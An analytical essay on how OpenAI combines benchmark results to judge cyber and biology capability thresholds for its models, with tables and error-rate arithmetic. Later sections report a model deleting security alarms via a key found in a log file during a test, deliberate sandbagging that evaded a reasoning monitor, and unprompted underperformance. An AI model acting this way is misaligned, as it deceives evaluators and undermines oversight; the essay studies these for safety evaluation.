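In December 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, and explained its assessment of the model in the *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that every one required the same three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It measures each skill with one benchmark.

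| Skill | Benchmark | How OpenAI counts attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | A challenge counts if one of 12 attempts solves it |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, 34 real flaws in web applications | Average success of single attempts, over three tries |
| End-to-end automation | Cyber Range, 11 simulated networks | A scenario counts if one of 16 attempts succeeds |

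OpenAI says a model must excel on all three benchmarks to reach High, but that this is not sufficient because each benchmark is easier than a real operation. Capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders and less clutter than real networks.

A model that found and exploited serious vulnerabilities at scale but could not run a whole attack would meet the definition of High and fail the test for it. OpenAI justifies the test on the grounds that past incidents of either kind needed all three skills. The test is sound only if future incidents will need them too.

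GPT-5.2-Codex had the best capture-the-flag result of any OpenAI model so far and passed 8 of the 11 range scenarios, but OpenAI judged it below High because it was not consistent enough. Its CVE-Bench result was strong but insufficient, and OpenAI argued that even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are incompatible with attacks at scale.

### Rules inside the rule

Each range scenario is conjunctive, since the model has to exploit several weaknesses in turn to reach the goal. The rule across attempts is disjunctive, because one success in 16 is enough. The rule across scenarios is compensatory, because OpenAI reports the share of scenarios passed, so a pass on one makes up for a failure on another. The rule across the three benchmarks is conjunctive again.

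This combination can reward an unreliable model. Suppose an erratic model succeeds in one attempt out of five on every scenario, while a steady model succeeds every time on eight scenarios and never on the other three. The erratic model has a 97% chance of passing each scenario (1 − 0.8^16), so it will probably score close to 100%, against 73% for the steady one. The range score is therefore poor evidence of consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench instead. But OpenAI's own experts consider the CVE-Bench flaws relatively straightforward, and a model that is dependable on single web flaws could still be erratic over a long attack.

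The share of scenarios passed also depends on which scenarios are in the set. OpenAI changed the set twice in five months.

| Model | 11 scenarios (December 2025) | 15 scenarios (February–March 2026) | 13 scenarios (May 2026) | Treated as High in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 81.8% | 60% | – | No |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 72.7% | 53.3% | – | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 80% | 76.9% | Yes |
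| GPT-5.4 Thinking | – | 73.3% | 69.2% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | – | – | 76.9% | Yes |

GPT-5.2-Codex's score fell by 19 points because the unchanged model failed all four scenarios that OpenAI added in February. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI treats as High, scored 69.2% on the May set, less than GPT-5.2-Codex scored in December. Anyone who compared the published percentages without checking the scenarios would conclude that OpenAI had lowered its standard.

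### From below High to Critical

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model passed all three "canary" thresholds, which OpenAI had set on the three benchmarks as warning signs. OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but that it could no longer rule this out and would treat the model as High as a precaution. A commentary, *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised the decision to treat an unresolved case as High.

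GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex at capture-the-flag. Its range score was much higher (80% against 53.3% on the same 15 scenarios), but its CVE-Bench score was only slightly higher, at 90% against 87%. CVE-Bench has 34 challenges with three tries each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. Chance could move either score by up to about six points. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.2-Codex fell below the cutoff on this benchmark, so if both scores are comparable with those it used, the cutoff lies between them. Under a conjunctive rule, a noisy difference of this size on one benchmark can keep a model below the capability threshold whatever its scores on the others.

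These results let us work out when other rules would have triggered the High safeguards. One of these rules adds an outside test, CyScenarioBench, which the security company Irregular uses to measure whether a model can carry out multi-stage attacks.

| Rule | First model treated as High | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of OpenAI's three benchmarks | GPT-5.2-Codex or an earlier model | December 2025 or before |
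| All three benchmarks (OpenAI's rule) | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 |
| All three, and at least one CyScenarioBench scenario | GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 |

The top row assumes that OpenAI did not change its pass mark for capture-the-flag challenges. GPT-5.3-Codex passed with the same result as GPT-5.2-Codex. Each additional requirement delayed the verdict by weeks or months while more capable models were already in use.

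In March, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) repeated the reasoning about canary thresholds, although the model failed four range scenarios, one more than GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, still calls the three benchmarks necessary but not sufficient, though it no longer mentions canary thresholds. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High because its results closely match those of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

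This argument from similarity assumes that two models with similar scores have similar weak points. GPT-5.5 Instant failed the simplest scenario about secretly controlling a compromised machine, which GPT-5.4 Thinking passed, but it passed two that GPT-5.4 Thinking failed. OpenAI also used a comparison to place GPT-5.5 Instant below High for AI self-improvement. It ran no tests in that area because the model is weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests. A model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at one subskill, although a large gap makes this less likely.

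A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability if it satisfies either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it said it now believed the model had done so, and confirmed that either condition is enough.

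The evidence OpenAI published is mainly about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a newer set of 20, and Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving it. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account. If OpenAI had required both conditions, it would also have needed evidence of whole attacks on well-defended targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports strong results on long scenarios but no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets, so the verdict would have been much less clear.

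### Irregular's results across five models

Irregular tested five of the models discussed here. It uses isolated challenges in three areas (attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading detection) and the CyScenarioBench scenarios, where a model must plan, choose between branches and recover when something goes wrong. A scenario counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once. The results for GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking appear in OpenAI's reports, and the others in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and its report on Astra.

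| Model | Networks | Vulnerabilities | Evasion | Scenarios solved | Average scenario success | OpenAI's cyber level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | None | 0% | Below High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% | None | 0% | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% | 5 of 11 | 11% | High, as a precaution |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 7 of 11 | 28% | High |
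| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 9 of 10 | 59% | Critical |

Averaging the three isolated scores would have hidden the change between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking. The average was 69% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 70% for both of the next two models, while the number of solved scenarios rose from none to five. Using only the weakest score, evasion, would have hidden the whole trend, because it stayed between 48% and 56% from the model below High to the one at Critical.

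This is probably partly because the isolated challenges leave out a subskill. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex often identified a plausible way in but could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. Irregular considered the model "materially similar" to GPT-5.2-Codex, and described High as a conservative posture that canary thresholds may trigger. But OpenAI's range scenarios showed a clear improvement. Two evaluators could therefore have applied the same conjunctive rule and disagreed about the model if one relied on Irregular's tests and the other on OpenAI's.

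Differences of ten points between rows in the table mean little, because Irregular changed some of the challenges and the software around the models. When Irregular retested GPT-5.2-Codex in February, OpenAI reported scores of 68%, 75% and 52%, instead of the earlier 79%, 80% and 49%. The rise in solved scenarios is probably too large for such changes to explain.

Adding a skill to a conjunctive list can also change whether a model reaches the threshold. Requiring 70% on evasion, for example, would place Astra below it. OpenAI mentions avoiding discovery as a benefit of consistency, but none of its three benchmarks measures evasion on its own, and evasion does not appear in the definition of Critical.

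### Different rules in biology and at other companies

OpenAI uses a more lenient rule in biology. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four tests for the High threshold, each with a mark based on the performance of human experts. OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer.

| Test | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes | Mark |
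|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Correcting published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed three of four tests, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. Under the conjunctive rule that OpenAI uses in cybersecurity, failing the test on published protocols would have kept it below High. Without the treatment of refusals, it would have passed only two tests. OpenAI does not always require three passes, however. It treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High in biology even though that model missed the marks for both published and unpublished protocols. For Critical, OpenAI ran four tests of biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Astra passed none of them,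 so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. Any of the rules discussed here would support that conclusion.

The two rules can be consistent with each other. OpenAI thinks learning practical laboratory work is one of the main bottlenecks for a novice, and all four biology tests for High measure that ability. If several tests measure the same ability, failing one may just reflect measurement error. The three cyber benchmarks are meant to measure different skills, so failing one may mean the model lacks a necessary skill.

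Other developers have combined evidence in other ways. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, though it had not established that the model had done so. Google DeepMind's safety reports from 2025 use alert thresholds, set below the capability level to give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one cyber level but not the level itself. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its Critical level for a model that would uniquely enable at least one scenario leading to catastrophe. That rule is disjunctive across scenarios but conjunctive within each, since the model has to make the whole scenario possible.

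### How test errors add up

Every test sometimes misses a real capability or finds one that isn't there. Suppose an evaluator has three independent tests of the same capability. Each detects the capability 90% of the time when it exists and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when it doesn't.

| Rule | Detects a real capability | Raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests positive | 73% | 0.1% |
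| At least two positive | 97% | 3% |
| At least one positive | 99.9% | 27% |

A rule that requires a model to pass all three tests before it is flagged misses a dangerous model more than a quarter of the time, and a rule that requires only one pass wrongly flags the same share of harmless models. Requiring two of the three produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single test.

The result differs when the tests measure three separate skills and only a model with all of them is dangerous. Suppose each test has the same error rates for its own skill. The table gives the chance that a rule reports a dangerous model.

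| Skills the model really has | All three positive | At least two positive | At least one positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three (dangerous) | 73% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Two | 8% | 83% | 99% |
| One | 0.9% | 17% | 92% |
| None | 0.1% | 3% | 27% |

The two-of-three rule now works badly because it raises a false alarm for 83% of the models that lack one necessary skill. The conjunctive rule correctly requires all three skills but still misses 27% of dangerous models. An evaluator can reduce those misses by testing each skill three times instead of once, for nine tests in total. If the tests are independent and a model must pass a majority of them for every skill, the rule detects 92% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for about 3% of models with just two of the skills.

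Each skill added to a conjunctive list makes it more likely that a dangerous model will be missed. If each test detects its skill 90% of the time, a list of five skills detects 59% of dangerous models and a list of ten detects only 35%. To detect 95% of them with a list of three, each test would have to detect its skill about 98% of the time.

These figures assume independent errors. If one cause, such as poor software around the model, makes all the tests miss the same dangerous models, the three rules give similar results and extra tests add little. If the tests always agree, each rule detects 90% of dangerous models and falsely flags 10% of the others.

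### Ruling out a danger because a skill is missing

OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below the High threshold by arguing that a harm requires a certain skill, the model lacks that skill, and so the model cannot cause the harm. Safety teams often find this argument attractive because one test can settle a case, however well the model does elsewhere, without an estimate of how the other skills combine. The argument depends on three conditions.

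A conjunctive rule is justified only if the skill it requires is necessary. OpenAI's evidence for this is that past severe incidents all required the skill, but people carried out those attacks, and an AI system might succeed in another way. A small number of incidents can also miss exceptions. Even if all 20 incidents in a study needed a skill, up to about 14% of similar incidents might not (at 14%, the chance that all 20 would need it is 0.86^20, or about 5%).

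Lacking a skill rules out a capability only if nothing else can supply that skill. A person, a tool or repeated attempts can fill the gap, and so can a route that the evaluators did not foresee. In a range scenario called EDR Evasion, the model has to learn a network's detection rules and avoid setting off alarms. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex set off so many that it could not finish. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the system that collects the alarms, deleted them and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model failed, and OpenAI recorded the scenario as a failure. That is a fair score for evasion, but it is weak support for the claim that a model without this skill can't complete an attack, because real networks also contain badly protected log files.

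Finally, the test has to draw out the model's best performance. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, more training or longer attempts could reveal more. During Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes gave up or asked for hints against its instructions, and the testers had to restart it. Without the restarts, the model would have seemed less capable than it was.

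A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so, its accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. These experiments did not test whether Astra sandbags unprompted. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on biology or chemistry questions even when its instructions gave it no explicit reason to.

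Sandbagging is most effective under a conjunctive rule, because a model needs to fail only one test to stay below the threshold. If a dangerous model hides one of three skills so that the test detects it only 10% of the time, the conjunctive rule flags the model 8% of the time, the same rate as for a model that has only two of the skills. The disjunctive rule still flags it 99% of the time.

Even when a model is trying to pass, a failed test is limited evidence that it lacks a skill. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a necessary skill, and the test has the error rates used above. After one failed test the chance is 10%, and after a second, independent failure it is about 1%. A developer who relies on this argument needs a test that rarely misses the skill, but false alarms matter much less.

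### Early warning from parts, late proof from the whole

Component scores and end-to-end tests reach warning levels at different times. Suppose an attack has 20 independent, equally hard steps, and a model's failure rate at each step halves every four months.

| Month | Reliability of each step | End-to-end success | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |
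| 4 | 80% | 1% | 17% |
| 8 | 90% | 12% | 87% |
| 12 | 95% | 36% | over 99% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 60% | over 99% |

A developer who raises the alarm when component scores reach 80% would do so in month 4, when the model completes 1% of its attacks end to end. A developer who waits until it completes half of them would do so in about month 14. OpenAI's rule of one success in 16 attempts has an even chance of triggering by about month 6. Requiring the whole attack to succeed, but only once in several attempts, gives an earlier warning than waiting for a 50% success rate.

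Irregular's results follow a similar pattern. In December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex solved about 80% of the isolated challenges in two areas but could not solve any of the long scenarios. GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of the scenarios 11 weeks later, and Astra solved nine of ten in September. An evaluator who had tracked only the scenarios would have had little warning of the rise.

But component scores can give a warning long before it is useful, or one that never comes true. A model may handle each step well in isolation but fail to combine them, and the list of components may leave out the one that matters, as Irregular's isolated challenges seem to have left out coherence over several stages. An end-to-end test doesn't require anyone to list the subskills in advance, but it is expensive and gives little information while models rarely succeed.

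An early warning is useful mainly if a developer acts on it. OpenAI acted on its canary thresholds when it applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex before it had evidence that the model could carry out attacks at scale.

### What each mistake costs

The best rule for combining several tests of one capability depends on how common dangerous models are and how harmful each type of mistake is. Suppose evaluators run the three independent tests described earlier on 1,000 models, 100 of which are dangerous.

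| Rule | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All three tests positive | 27 | 1 |
| At least two positive | 3 | 25 |
| At least one positive | 0.1 | 244 |

Moving from "all" to "two of three" prevents 24 misses but adds 24 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Moving from "two of three" to "any" prevents only about three more misses and adds 219 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 81 times as bad as a false alarm. If one model in 100 were dangerous instead of one in ten, these ratios would rise from 1 and 81 to 11 and 891, because a larger share of the alarms would be false.

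The case for "any" is therefore strongest when a miss could be catastrophic or hard to reverse. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights can't add safeguards to the copies afterwards. The case for "all" is strongest when an alarm is very disruptive and a miss does limited damage. In cybersecurity, false alarms can also hinder defenders, who need the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it ultimately intends, and warns that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work.

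When the tests measure different necessary skills, a developer who wants to miss fewer dangerous models should lower the pass mark on each test rather than require fewer skills. Suppose a lower mark raises each test's detection rate from 90% to 97% and its false-alarm rate from 10% to 25%. A rule that requires all three skills then flags 91% of dangerous models, up from 73%, and 24% of models that lack one skill, up from 8%. Requiring only two of the three at the original marks would flag 97% of dangerous models, but also 83% of models that lack one skill.

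The harm done by a false alarm also depends on the response it triggers. In August, when OpenAI could not yet say whether Astra was Critical, it restricted the model's network and tool access, added monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements. It could have reversed any of these steps if later tests had shown the model to be less capable. Permanently cancelling a model because of a false alarm would do far more harm, so a decision to cancel would need stronger evidence.
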